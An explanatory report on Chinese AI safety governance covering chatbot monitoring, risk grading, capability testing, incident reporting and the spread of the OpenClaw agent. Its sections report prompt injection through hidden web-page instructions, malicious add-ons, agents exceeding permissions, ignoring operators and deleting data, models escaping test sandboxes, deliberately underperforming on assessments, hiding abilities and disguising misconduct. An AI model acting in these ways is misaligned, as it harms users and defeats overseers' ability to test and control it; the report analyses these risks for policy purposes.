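A more serious limit is that none of the 31 risks in the examination concerns whether a model can help build a biological weapon, deceives its testers or resists shutdown, though a dangerous answer about explosives might fail under terrorism or harm to health. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) concludes that Chinese rules so far mainly target harmful content and security breaches, and that catastrophic risk falls largely outside them. It also treats the numerical pass marks as evidence that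 regulators are willing to impose safety standards based on capability. That seems too generous, because the pass marks measure what a model will say and would not detect a new ability that its answers did not reveal.

CSET's translators doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, given how fiercely Chinese developers compete and how quickly they replace their models. The doubt applies most to the rules on training data, because outsiders can easily check what a model refuses, but only the company can see what it trained on.

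### After launch

After a chatbot is released, the company must keep monitoring both what users type and what the chatbot answers. The basic safety standard requires continuous monitoring of user input for attacks, such as hidden instructions or attempts to extract data. The company must also use keywords and classifiers (software that sorts text into categories) to detect illegal or unhealthy input, and tell users in advance that it will suspend anyone who keeps entering it. It must repeat the safety assessment after each important update of the model.

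The company also needs enough human monitors for the size of the service. Their duties include following national policy and analysing complaints from third parties, and an assessor can interview them to check whether they understand the job. According to AI Safety in China, TC260's emergency guidelines of September 2025 recommend real-time monitoring of inputs, outputs, model parameters and system traffic, with automatic alerts.

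If the monitors find illegal content, Article 14 of the Interim Measures requires the company to stop generating it, remove it, retrain the model to correct the fault and report to the authorities. If a user is breaking the law with the chatbot, the company must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep the records and report to the authorities. Article 11, however, forbids companies to collect unnecessary personal information or to illegally retain conversations that identify a user. A firm can obey both articles, since Article 11 bans only illegal retention, but a compliance officer who is unsure will probably keep the log, because failing to produce a record during an inspection is the more immediate danger.

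The standard requires a chatbot that runs on a phone to have a security module on the device. The module checks the model's output against a keyword list and stores safety logs, which it must be able to either upload when the phone is online or export locally. The standard doesn't specify who receives the uploaded logs.

Services that offer continuous emotional interaction, such as virtual companions, have extra duties from July 2026. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes how regulators dropped a draft requirement that a human take over the conversation when a user seemed suicidal. The final regulation instead asks companies to take "necessary intervention measures" and reach a guardian or emergency contact. Companies must still monitor intimate conversations to detect a crisis, but they don't have to pay for staff to take over.

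When officials inspect a provider, Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires it to explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms on request and to give technical help. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, told state television that evaluation combines the company's own assessment, third-party checks, and reviews and spot checks by regulators, CNR reported. Neither the Interim Measures nor the standard provides for a live feed from a company's monitoring system to the state, though Chen Yixin's proposed supervision platform may add one.

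Enforcement records give some idea of what the inspections look for. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a review of the year by lawyers, describes a national CAC campaign in 2025 whose first phase targeted unfiled models. In Shanghai, the local CAC office had 15 platforms, including Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and Pinduoduo, remove unfiled AI products, face and voice cloning tools, and advertising for both. By June the platforms had blocked or removed more than 820,000 items, dealt with over 1,400 accounts and taken down more than 2,700 agents. The same month, the office summoned the makers of Zhumengdao, a role-play chatbot app, over vulgar content from its virtual characters.

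These totals come from the authorities themselves and mix very different things, with an advertisement for a voice cloner and an unfiled chatbot each counted as one item. They do show that officials enforce the filing rule. According to the lawyers' summary, most of the published penalties concern content or missing filings, as one would expect from a system that examines content and filings.

If the company refuses to correct a fault, or the case is serious, regulators can order it to suspend the service under Article 21, on top of penalties in other laws. In October 2025 the legislature added an article on AI to one of those laws, the Cybersecurity Law. Under the new Article 20, the state will support AI research, improve ethical guidelines, and strengthen risk monitoring, evaluation and safety oversight. AI Safety in China points out that the article is in the chapter on support and promotion,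 which describes what the state will do, and that it creates no new duty for developers. It does give officials a statute to cite when they build monitoring systems.

### Who is exempt

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and other organizations from these requirements if they "research, develop, and use" generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The Hangzhou company could train its chatbot for a year and let every employee use it, and Article 17 would not apply until it opened the service to the public.

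The research exemption makes sense because a half-trained model would fail the content examination, and making a laboratory file each experiment would slow research without protecting the public. A group including the lead drafters of two expert proposals for a Chinese AI law and co-authors from Alibaba and DeepSeek argued in *Science* that the exemptions for research and open-source releases help make Chinese regulation friendly to innovation. The group also called for more caution about frontier models.

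Research does face some review, however. According to AI Safety in China, the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued measures on AI ethics in April 2026. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up ethics committees to review AI projects before they begin, or hire an outside service centre to do it. Certain high-risk projects also need a second review by experts. The 2025 draft, which the final measures largely follow, named systems that merge humans and machines, systems that steer public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems.

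Ethics committees review project plans, so they can stop a bad project but are poorly placed to notice when a good one produces a model with an unplanned ability. How much they achieve will depend on standards for risk assessment and reviewer skills, which CAICT and another institute have yet to write.

### Five levels of risk

The rules described so far treat all public chatbots much alike. TC260 has been trying to change that by grading applications. Version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework only proposed the idea. Version 2.0 set out five levels, which SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. An assessor grades an application by the setting in which people use it, how intelligent the system is, and how widely it has spread.

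Version 3.0 keeps the same three dimensions but changes what follows from a grade. Principle 1.2 of TC260's text links the grade directly to countermeasures, and the South Korean commentary in OhmyNews describes a layered scheme with detailed rules for each industry beneath the five levels. The same commentary reports that TC260 has added regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials under relaxed rules, with entry criteria for each sector and conditions under which participants are exempt from liability. These are different from the closed test environments, also called sandboxes, that models have escaped from.

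For the Hangzhou company, the grade would depend more on the product than the model. A chatbot that recommends restaurants would presumably rank near the bottom, while the same model advising a hospital or a power station would rank much higher. This approach makes sense for most harms, because they depend on how a system is used. It works less well for a very capable model with few users, which would score high on intelligence and low on scale. Its grade would then depend on how the assessor weighs the two.

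The grades aren't binding yet, but Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law said on state television, in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), that regulators can measure companies against the Framework. Wen added that companies that follow it voluntarily may earn more trust from customers. Without the power to fine companies under the Framework, regulators will probably use it mainly to decide which ones to inspect.

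A new group inside TC260 is responsible for turning the grades into standards. The committee set up the AI Safety Working Group, known as WG9, on 20 March 2026 to take over AI safety, which had shared a group with quantum computing. AI Safety in China lists its chair as Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, with vice-chairs from CNCERT, CAICT, a police research institute and a state centre for security evaluation. The first of TC260's priorities for 2026 is classifying and grading AI applications, and others include agents and guardrails, the filters around a model. At the first meeting, Zhou asked the group to anticipate frontier risks and explore ways for countries to recognise each other's test results. None of the published priorities is devoted to dangerous capabilities, although agent safety overlaps with them.

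### When the chatbot becomes an agent

If the company now lets its chatbot book travel, send email and make payments, the content examination covers very little of this activity, since an agent can do damage without writing any forbidden text.

In guidelines on AI agents issued on 8 May 2026, three agencies ask developers to detect improper behaviour, intervene, block it and recover from it, and to leave the final decision to the user. They also ask developers to guard against poisoned data and manipulated algorithms, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, an analysis by Chinese lawyers on the legal website Mondaq, stresses that the guidelines are policy and not law. The guidelines set principles and safety "bottom lines", and propose governing agents by category and grade.

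The lawyers nevertheless see a reason for companies to keep careful logs. If an agent makes a payment that nobody wanted and the dispute goes to court, a company that can't show who authorised what may lose for lack of evidence. Civil liability may therefore lead companies to record agents' actions sooner than the guidelines do.

Leaving the final decision to the user has two weaknesses. People who approve dozens of requests a day stop reading them. The lawyers describe a subtler problem, in which an attacker feeds a finance agent a forged invoice, the agent recommends urgent payment in fluent, confident language, and the manager approves it. The log will show a human decision, and investigators may never check what led to it. Giving the user the final decision protects against an agent that oversteps its permissions, but much less against one that misleads the user.

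Chinese researchers have built tools that match the four verbs of the guidelines fairly closely. AI Safety in China describes AIR, a system from Tianjin University that plugs into an agent's working loop, detects an incident, guides the agent through containing and repairing it, and writes a new rule to prevent a repeat. In tests on agents that write code, operate computers or control robots, it succeeded more than 90% of the time at each stage. But Yang Min's team at Fudan University found that weaker agents cause harm through incompetence, while stronger ones learn to disguise misconduct as legitimate work. A detector that works well on weaker agents may do considerably worse on stronger ones, so a company would have to retest it with each new model.

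Appendix 2 of the Framework's version 3.0 sets out a scheme for managing agents, which OhmyNews compares to a personnel department. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a human signs off on high-risk operations. When a company retires an agent, it revokes the agent's credentials and ends any processes still running. The identity is the most useful of these measures for monitoring, because without it an investigator can't tell which of a thousand agents deleted a database. China already has a technical document on agent identity, published in 2026.

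TC260 published a 90-page report on agents in spring 2026 that identifies 11 threats and proposes eight standards. Six are planned for the next year or two, starting with a basic security framework. China has begun to draft a national standard on agent safety that, unlike the chatbot standard, would be mandatory. No draft has appeared yet, so it is unclear whether it will set numerical requirements, as the chatbot standard does. Such requirements are easier to inspect, since an inspector can check whether an agent halted within a fixed time in 99 trials out of 100, but would find it hard to check whether a company had met a requirement to "improve the ability to block."

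### Testing what models can do

Filing applies to services, so learning whether models in general are becoming more dangerous requires testing the models themselves, repeatedly and with the same tests. Two organisations in China, CAICT and Concordia AI, do this publicly.

CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark in 2024 and released version 2.0 on 10 February 2026. The original covered harmful content, resistance to attack and safety in applications. According to AI Safety in China, the new version adds frontier safety, which includes self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. It also adds safety in particular settings, such as energy, finance and transport, and covers agents and the platforms they run on. On paper, these additions address most of the complaints about the filing examination.

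The published results cover far less. During 2025 CAICT reported only on hallucinations and the security of coding models, which was narrower than its 2024 plan. Its first results for 2026 dealt with agents that run on phones and similar devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. This is slight evidence that training a model to avoid harmful content does not teach it to refuse harmful tasks. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new scope, and it gave no date for the rest.

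CAICT also anonymises its results, so readers learn that some models failed but not which ones. Anonymity may make companies more willing to cooperate, and the ministry that oversees the institute may well see the names. But customers can't see them, and neither can foreign governments that might otherwise have accepted a Chinese test in place of their own. The foreword to CAICT's AI safety governance blue book (2026) acknowledges that safety testing is becoming more difficult and that traditional management mechanisms are poorly suited to AI.

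Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform is independent of the state and the developers, but Concordia has ties to both. It wrote a risk management framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose director chairs WG9, and is itself a member of WG9. Its newsletter, AI Safety in China, is also a main English source on both the platform and CAICT's tests. Concordia's criticism of CAICT is specific and checkable, but it comes from an organisation that runs its own tests.

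The platform gives leading Chinese and foreign models a separate Risk Index for cyber offence, biological risk, chemical risk and loss of control. Its first report, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, tracked the cumulative maximum, which is the highest index any model had reached by a given date. Over one year it rose 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biological risk, 17% in chemical risk and 50% in loss of control. The cumulative maximum can't fall, and it doesn't show whether the average model became riskier.

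Index scores for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in all four areas, while those for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax spiked early and then declined. GPT and Claude were among the most capable models of the period, so the index evidently reflects safeguards as well as ability. It is therefore a fair guide to the risk of a model as its developer offers it, but a worse guide to the risk once someone removes the safeguards.

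Three findings followed in 2026, all from Concordia's own publications or events. In May, Concordia summarized its first-quarter report in an AI Safety in China headline, reporting that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. One explanation is that developers improve what regulators and customers test, and the filing examination rewards refusal but does not test for deception. However, the platform includes foreign models, which are not subject to that examination, so Chinese rules can't fully explain the pattern.

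In July Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and presented findings on 47 frontier models. HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026) reports four new challenges. Models can find software flaws on their own and might exploit them. AI has begun to improve itself in ways that can produce unforeseen behaviour. Agents are becoming part of the software that runs banks, hospitals and factories. Automated research has cut the time from hypothesis to next version from years to days, which leaves people far less time to review anything. This last change is the hardest on the monitoring system, because the company refreshes its question bank once a month, a pace suited to models that changed a few times a year.

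On 12 August Concordia reported that several models had crossed a key threshold and that risk indices had risen severalfold, far more than the 17% to 50% in the first report. The increase is consistent with what other testers saw that month, including the sandbox escape of Kimi K3 in London. Its size is harder to judge because a new version of a platform can change the scores by changing the tests. The two sets of figures are comparable only if Concordia rescored the older models with the new method.

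In all such testing, a model may behave differently once it detects the test, and TC260 cites models that deliberately performed worse to get a more favourable assessment. A safety score can therefore partly reflect whether the model recognised the test.

### Models that never leave the company

In the year before its launch, the Hangzhou company might also have a second, stronger model that it never intends to release and that its engineers use to write code and run experiments. The company would file nothing for this model, and no regulator would spot-check its answers. CAICT and Concordia would be unlikely to test it either, because only the company could give them the access they need. The ethics committee, if it works as the measures intend, would have approved the project at the outset.

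The risks that now worry Chinese officials most would first appear before release. Wang Lihong's warning in September concerned models that broke out during pre-release safety tests. The preface to version 3.0 calls for vigilance about AI that speeds up its own development, which would happen inside a laboratory, probably months before the public saw a product. If an unreleased agent broke into someone else's system, the CAC might first hear of it from the victim.

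The rest of the monitoring depends on the companies' own promises. Seventeen Chinese developers, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed safety commitments in December 2024, promising to assess models before release and keep testing them throughout their life. In December 2026 DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on systemic risk, described in ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*. DeepSeek must analyse any model at or above the global frontier against its red lines, and it will not publish the model's weights without showing a sufficient margin of safety. No Chinese regulation requires this much. But the graded conditions apply to release, and DeepSeek keeps its justification for going ahead in its internal records.

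Zhang and colleagues propose that regulators make such policies compulsory. Every frontier developer would have to state which dangerous abilities it tests for, the level at which each becomes alarming and the precautions it will then take. It would also have to repeat the tests at set intervals during research and development, so the rule would cover models that are never released. Developers would still be assessing their own models. Anthropic has argued for independent monitors inside AI companies to solve that problem, but China has not proposed them, according to the Reuters report in The Standard.

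## How are warnings issued, and what happened with OpenClaw?

When a company's monitoring detects a fault, two sets of Chinese rules apply. TC260 guidelines describe how to grade and handle the incident, and CAC regulations set the deadline for reporting it to the authorities. Under both, information goes from the company to the state, whereas bodies such as CNCERT and the industry ministry issue warnings to the public. In early 2026, these bodies had to deal with OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread through China within weeks.

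### How a company grades an incident

TC260 adopted its emergency response guidelines for generative AI on 15 September 2025, nine months after publishing a draft. Digital Policy Alert's *China*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, describes them as a guide to carrying out the Interim Measures, for providers and for the departments that respond to incidents.

The scheme comes from disaster management. China's Emergency Response Law divides the handling of emergencies into four phases, and Zhang and colleagues point out that TC260 applies the same division to AI. The national emergency plan of February 2025 had already listed AI security, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, as a field that needs "mass monitoring and prevention".

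A chatbot company prepares by writing a plan for each kind and level of incident, setting up a response team and running drills. In the monitoring and early-warning stage, it collects data on the running model and sets automatic alerts. When an alert proves real, the team grades the incident, activates the plan, investigates and contains the damage, such as by suspending the service or retraining the model. It then reports to the regulator and restores the service. Afterwards, the company reviews the incident and corrects its plans and training. "Early warning" here means an alarm inside the company, which is much narrower than Xi's sentence to the Politburo suggests.

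Summaries of the guidelines disagree on the number of incident types. AI Safety in China gives three, while MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) counts ten. LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) suggests why. TC260 took its classification from a general cybersecurity standard, and the legal notice names content, data and attack incidents "among others". Those three are probably the types that matter most for AI.

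Content incidents involve illegal or harmful output. Data incidents include leaks, tampering and poisoned training data, and attacks include altering a model or flooding a service until it fails. TC260 classifies a model's sharing of hacking techniques as a content incident, so a chatbot explaining how to break into a power company is the same type of incident as one writing separatist slogans, and only the severity grade can distinguish them.

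The team sets that grade, from Level 1 (most severe) to Level 4, based on how important the affected service or data is, how much business the company loses, and how much harm society suffers. TC260's example of a Level 1 incident is large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security, and its Level 2 example is a mass leak of sensitive personal data. Companies should report incidents at Levels 1 to 3 immediately, and Level 4 incidents as a matter of routine.

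The CAC's rules on cybersecurity incident reporting, in force since 1 November 2025, set the deadlines. They apply to every "network operator" in China, which includes anyone who provides a service through a network. The rules also use a four-level scale. *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025), a guide by the law firm Mayer Brown, gives the numbers.

| Level | Personal data lost | Direct economic loss | Complete outage of critical infrastructure |
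|---|---|---|---|
| Particularly major | Over 100 million people | Over 100 million yuan | 6 hours or more |
| Major | Over 10 million people | Over 20 million yuan | 1 hour or more |
| Relatively major | Over 1 million people | Over 5 million yuan | 10 minutes or more |
| Ordinary | Below these thresholds, but still a definite threat to security, order or the public interest | | |

An incident has to meet only one criterion to reach a level, and the table doesn't list every criterion. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), gives more examples for the third level. One is an outage in an area such as power, transport or medical care that disrupts daily life for over 100,000 people, which would include an AI system failing across a city's hospitals. Another is an attack that puts illegal content on a company's website, once people have shared the content more than 1,000 times or viewed it more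 than 10,000 times. Such an attack can therefore rank above a leak of 900,000 people's data.

Foreign readers need some care with the names. DLA Piper calls the third level "major", which is Mayer Brown's word for the second.

The CAC set out the deadlines in answers to reporters, published on Huanqiu, a news site in the People's Daily group. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to tell the department that oversees them and the police. Central government bodies have two hours to tell their own cyberspace office. Everyone else has four hours to tell the provincial CAC office. If the incident is major or worse, the office that receives the report must pass it to the national level within half an hour for critical infrastructure, or one hour for the rest. Beijing should therefore learn of a major incident at an ordinary company within five hours, and at a power grid within 90 minutes.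 (China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, an English translation, has provincial offices pass on every report, but the CAC's own explanation limits the duty to the top two levels.)

### Grading an invented leak

Suppose a company in Hangzhou runs a chatbot with 40 million users. At 9:00 one morning an automatic alert goes off, and by 10:00 engineers have found a bug that let strangers read the conversations of 3 million people, with names and phone numbers attached.

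This is a data incident, since nobody attacked the system and the model produced no illegal content. Under the CAC's thresholds, it is relatively major because it involves 3 million people, even though the 2 million yuan the company expects to lose in refunds would on its own make it only ordinary.

The TC260 guidelines make the incident harder to grade. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts, so a leak of 3 million conversations fits TC260's Level 2 example fairly well. The company could defend either grade. Its own deadline would be the same, but the provincial office in Zhejiang would have to alert Beijing within the hour only if the incident received the higher grade.

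DLA Piper counts the four hours from the moment the company becomes aware of the incident. A cautious company would count from the 9:00 alert and report by 13:00, rather than count from when its engineers confirmed the leak and wait until 14:00. The first report needs only the company's name, the affected system, and the basic facts: time, place, type, level, impact and what the company has done so far. The company can add the cause and the likely course of events promptly afterwards. It can report through the 12387 hotline, a website, email, fax or CNCERT's WeChat account. If it suspects that someone stole the data, it must also report to the police.

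Meanwhile the team switches off the conversation history, fixes the bug, tests the service and turns the feature back on. Within 30 days of resolving the incident, the company submits a review covering the causes, the harm, who was responsible and what it has changed.

If the bug had exposed 900,000 people, the CAC's rules would have set no deadline. Duties under other laws would still have applied, and TC260 would have expected a routine report.

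The rules create no new fines, but officials can punish a late or false report more heavily if serious harm follows. A company that took reasonable precautions, followed its plan and reported on time may get a lighter penalty or none. But DLA Piper warns that a report may lead officials to look into other matters, such as user consent and transfers of data abroad, and it therefore advises a careful internal assessment before filing. This is sound advice for a client, but it uses up part of the four-hour deadline and gives companies near a threshold a motive to choose the lower grade, so regulators probably see fewer borderline incidents than occur.

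### What the procedure leaves out

AI Safety in China found only brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks in TC260's guidelines, and none to loss of control or other dangerous misuse. The title of Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) reflects the guidelines' emphasis on content control. TC260 made preventing loss of control a principle of its Framework in the same month, so it must have known about the risk. Perhaps the drafters covered only incidents that companies had already seen.

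AI Safety in China defends the guidelines, arguing that response teams, drills and reporting lines build a capacity that could later be used against more extreme risks. That is partly right, because a team that can suspend a service within minutes can do so whatever the cause. But the team has to notice the problem first, and a keyword list won't catch a model copying itself to another server. To detect this, Zhang and colleagues suggest that cloud companies watch their data centres for signs of AI replicating on its own.

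The CAC's rules require prompt reports of damage, which can help officials limit it, but they do not require anyone to warn of damage still to come. They define an incident as an event that harms networks, systems or data and has a negative effect on the country, society or the economy. Under this definition, a company that discovers that its model hid its abilities during testing does not have to report it, because no harm has occurred yet.

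The CAC passes the reports on to the departments concerned, but none of the 14 articles in China Law Library's translation requires it to alert the public or other companies. If a second chatbot company had built its history feature from the same faulty component, it might not learn about the bug until its own users encountered it.

Even so, China is promoting this kind of procedure abroad. In August 2026, its industry ministry submitted the *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI* (2026), a draft on managing security incidents in generative AI services, to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms.

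### A lobster on every laptop

Both sets of rules assume that a company in China runs the system and monitors it. OpenClaw had no such company. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer whom OpenAI later hired, released it as open-source software in November 2025. According to Gordon's Fortune report *'Raise a lobster'* (2026), OpenClaw contains no model of its own. The user picks one from an AI company, and OpenClaw adds connections to other software, a memory of what the agent has done, and instructions for breaking a goal into steps. It runs on the user's own computer, where it can read email, answer messages and make bookings. The logo is a red lobster, so the Chinese phrase for using it was "raising a lobster".

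OpenClaw is risky because of the same access that makes it useful. The agent can see private data, communicate with the outside world, and read content from strangers. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report in a Malaysian newspaper, cites a researcher who called this combination a "lethal trifecta". In an attack known as prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page. If the agent reads the page and follows the instruction, it may send out the user's passwords without the user clicking on anything.

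A Chinese company that supplied the model could filter the text passing through it, but would not control what the agent did on the user's machine. The obligation to monitor fell on whoever had installed the software, which in March 2026 included students, pensioners and office workers. Gordon describes nearly 1,000 people lining up at Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen on a Friday afternoon while engineers set up OpenClaw on their laptops. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com and Baidu all offered OpenClaw or something based on it through their cloud services. Freelance engineers charged 500 yuan (72 dollars) to install it in customers' homes or offices.

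### The warnings in sequence

| 2026 | Warnings | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Late January | Researchers find malicious add-ons | Popular with developers and hobbyists |
| 5 February | Industry ministry's vulnerability database issues an alert | |
| Late February | | MiniMax launches its own version |
| 9–11 March | People's Daily interview, notices to state bodies, the ministry's "six dos and six don'ts" | Queue at Baidu, city subsidies |
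| Mid-March | CNCERT warning | SenseTime connects its office assistant to OpenClaw |
| About a week later | Ministry of State Security's manual | |
| By April | TC260's draft practice guide, tests of cloud providers | |

Researchers outside the government found security problems with OpenClaw before any Chinese agency commented publicly. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026), an advisory from Thailand's computer emergency team, reports that between 27 January and 1 February they counted more than 230 malicious "skills", the add-ons that teach OpenClaw new tasks. These posed as tools for cryptocurrency trading or managing social media, and their instructions tricked people into installing password-stealing software.

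AI Safety in China records that the industry ministry's database flagged "relatively high security risks" in certain versions of OpenClaw on 5 February. VOI's *China Warns of OpenClaw Security Threat*, an Indonesian report based on Reuters, adds that the ministry had found people running the software with weak security settings. The ministry asked organisations to check whether their systems were exposed to the internet and to tighten logins and access, but it did not ask anyone to stop using OpenClaw.

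On 11 March (the date given in Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)*, 2026), the same database published a much fuller text, the "six dos and six don'ts", which the ministry had written with agent providers and security companies. The Chinese version, as reprinted by People's Daily, covers offices, software operations, personal assistants and financial trading. It warns that a trading agent without a circuit breaker may go out of control (失控) and place order after order. Officials use the same word for AI escaping human control, but here it describes a program with access to a brokerage account, and the remedy is a human check and an emergency stop.

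The advice is that users should run the latest official version, keep the agent off the open internet, and give it only the permissions it needs. They should require a second confirmation before it deletes files, sends data or changes system settings. They should refuse any skill that asks them to download a ZIP file, run a script or enter a password. They should also keep detailed logs switched on. An IT department can do all of this, but probably few of the people in the queue at Tencent could.

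CNCERT's mid-March warning covered prompt injection, malicious add-ons, known flaws and accidental errors. It said that OpenClaw, having misunderstood an instruction, "may completely delete important information such as emails and core production data" (quoted by Zhang and colleagues). ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026) relayed the advisory to Thai readers on 16 March and named finance and energy as the sectors most at risk. China's central bank issued a separate warning about AI in finance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*.

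The Ministry of State Security followed with a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" (安全养殖手册), which also warned that the agent could spread misinformation. The manual used a lobster joke to explain software settings and passed 1 million views on the social network Xiaohongshu. On WeChat, users forwarded a People's Daily report on CNCERT's warning more than 100,000 times. These figures show how widely the warnings spread, but not how many people had installed OpenClaw or changed a setting.

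CNCERT then wrote separate guidance for ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers. TC260 drafted a practice guide that covers the software from installation and configuration to removal, including how to choose a cloud environment. The AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed industry body, concentrated on cloud providers, collecting good practices and running security tests. Working with providers is the most promising part of the response, because safe default settings protect thousands of users who will never read any guidance.

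### What the warnings changed

The clearest effect was inside the state. According to the Bloomberg report in The Star, government agencies and state companies, including the largest banks, received notices against installing OpenClaw on office computers. Some staff also could not use it on personal phones connected to the company's network, and one person said the ban extended to the families of military personnel. Several organisations told staff who already had it to inform their superiors, so that it could be checked and possibly removed. Other notices required only prior approval, so headlines about a ban on government computers are too simple.

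All of this came from anonymous sources. Parashuraman (2026) relayed the story for Reuters in *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, noting that Reuters could not immediately verify it. Neither the industry ministry nor the state assets regulator immediately answered Bloomberg's questions. The account is probably accurate because it is detailed and fits the public warnings of the same week, but these reports do not include the text of any notice.

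Companies carried on with OpenClaw despite the warnings. SenseTime announced on 12 March, a day after the ministry's list, that it had integrated its office assistant with OpenClaw. Tencent's shares rose 8.9% over the week of the warnings, and MiniMax's rose 27.4% in a shorter period. Investors evidently either did not expect the warnings to reduce demand or expected the big companies to gain if users moved from home-made installations to supported products, but share prices don't show which.

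The best evidence that ordinary users had second thoughts is a small market for removing OpenClaw, with some people paying to uninstall it within weeks of getting it. Gordon notes that the engineers who charged to install the software would also charge to uninstall it, and The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026) reports that paid removal services appeared on resale platforms as worry grew. But nobody has published a count of installations before and after the warnings, so it is unclear whether total use fell, slowed or kept growing.

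Technical repairs are easier to document. Researchers from CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University disclosed a vulnerability and supplied a patch. According to an alert for industrial firms, published on Huanqiu after the ministry's list, over 80 flaws had been disclosed.

That alert also shows how far local and central officials could diverge. It warned factories that OpenClaw tends to exceed its permissions and may ignore an operator's legitimate commands, which could stop a production line or wreck equipment. In March the city of Wuxi was offering up to 5 million yuan for breakthroughs in robotics and industrial applications that used OpenClaw. To attract startups, Shenzhen's Longgang district offered up to 10 million yuan to "one-person companies", which have a single shareholder.

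The cities can fairly be defended on the grounds that the ministry had advised people on using OpenClaw safely but had never told them not to use it, and that a subsidised startup might well build the safeguards factories needed. On this reading, central officials restricted the software where a leak would do the most harm and let the rest of the economy experiment. But neither Gordon nor Bloomberg mentions any security condition attached to the money. A startup applying in Wuxi had a financial reason to connect the agent to a robot quickly, and the only thing discouraging it was advice.

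There is little reporting of actual harm. Gordon describes agents that attackers tricked into uploading financial information and cryptocurrency wallet keys, and others that deleted emails and code. Bloomberg mentions a user whose agent sent hundreds of unwanted messages after gaining access to iMessage. Neither says these cases happened in China. Zhang and colleagues call the deletion of emails a "limited but real instance" of an AI departing from its user's intentions, but in the sentence they quote, CNCERT says only that this may happen.

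The warnings may have worked, or the danger may have been smaller than officials feared, but the reporting rules make it hard to tell. If an agent deletes ten years of a pensioner's email, the loss affects one person's data, while the CAC's reporting threshold is about a million people. Thousands of such losses on separate laptops would never add up to an incident that anyone had to report.

### Did the warnings come in time?

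How timely the ministry's February alert was depends on who needed warning. It came more than two months after OpenClaw's release and several days after researchers had started finding malicious add-ons. A repaired version probably existed by then, too. Tenable's *OpenClaw / Clawdbot / Moltbot &lt; 2026.1.29 多個弱點* (2026), an entry in a security company's database, covers flaws in versions before 2026.1.29, a number that looks like a release date of 29 January. For developers already using the software, the alert was late but still useful. On 9 February, four days after the alert, Tenable changed its entry to say that working attacks were available, so anyone who followed the ministry's advice promptly would have updated just before then.

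The alert came about a month before OpenClaw reached the general public. Gordon dates the cloud companies' products and the installation craze to the weeks before mid-March, and MiniMax launched its version in late February. These companies made OpenClaw accessible to beginners after the state had published its concerns. Some of them may have made it safer, since an agent on a rented server can do less damage than one on a family laptop, but no published comparison shows this.

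The month of lead time went mostly unused because the February alert did not reach the people who would need it. It appeared in a vulnerability database and covered versions and settings, so most of those who later queued at Tencent had no reason to read it. Warnings reached them only at the height of the craze. On 11 March, the day the ministry published its six dos and six don'ts, people were queueing at Baidu's headquarters in Beijing to get OpenClaw onto their laptops.

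Officials could have acted sooner by sending the cloud providers a notice in February, asking for safe default settings before launch. They could have done this without alarming the public, and it would have done little harm if the software had turned out to be a passing fashion. AI Safety in China describes the alliance's tests of those providers as coming only after the public warnings. Officials may have raised the matter privately with the companies in February, since Chinese regulators often work that way, but there is no evidence that they did.

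The CAC still considered the problem unresolved half a year later. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, the bureau deputy who warned about models escaping their tests, cited OpenClaw as an agent with too much access to its user's system and noted that many of its add-ons had proved risky. Global Times reported Wang as saying that such agents could turn from helpful assistants into "covert accomplices" in the wrong hands.

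## When is a warning worth acting on?

An early notice to cloud companies about OpenClaw would have cost so little that it made sense even if officials thought serious trouble unlikely. Weather forecasters have an exact method for this kind of judgement, the cost-loss model, which dates from the early twentieth century. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* explains it for users of forecasts from ECMWF, the European weather centre.

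Taking precautions costs C, whether or not harm was on its way. Doing nothing costs L if the harm comes and nothing if it doesn't. If the probability of harm is p, doing nothing costs p × L on average, so a person should act when p × L is more than C, or when p is more than C/L. Someone who can prevent a loss of 100 by spending 10 should act whenever the probability is above 10%, even if most of those precautions turn out to be unnecessary.

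### Scoring a warning system

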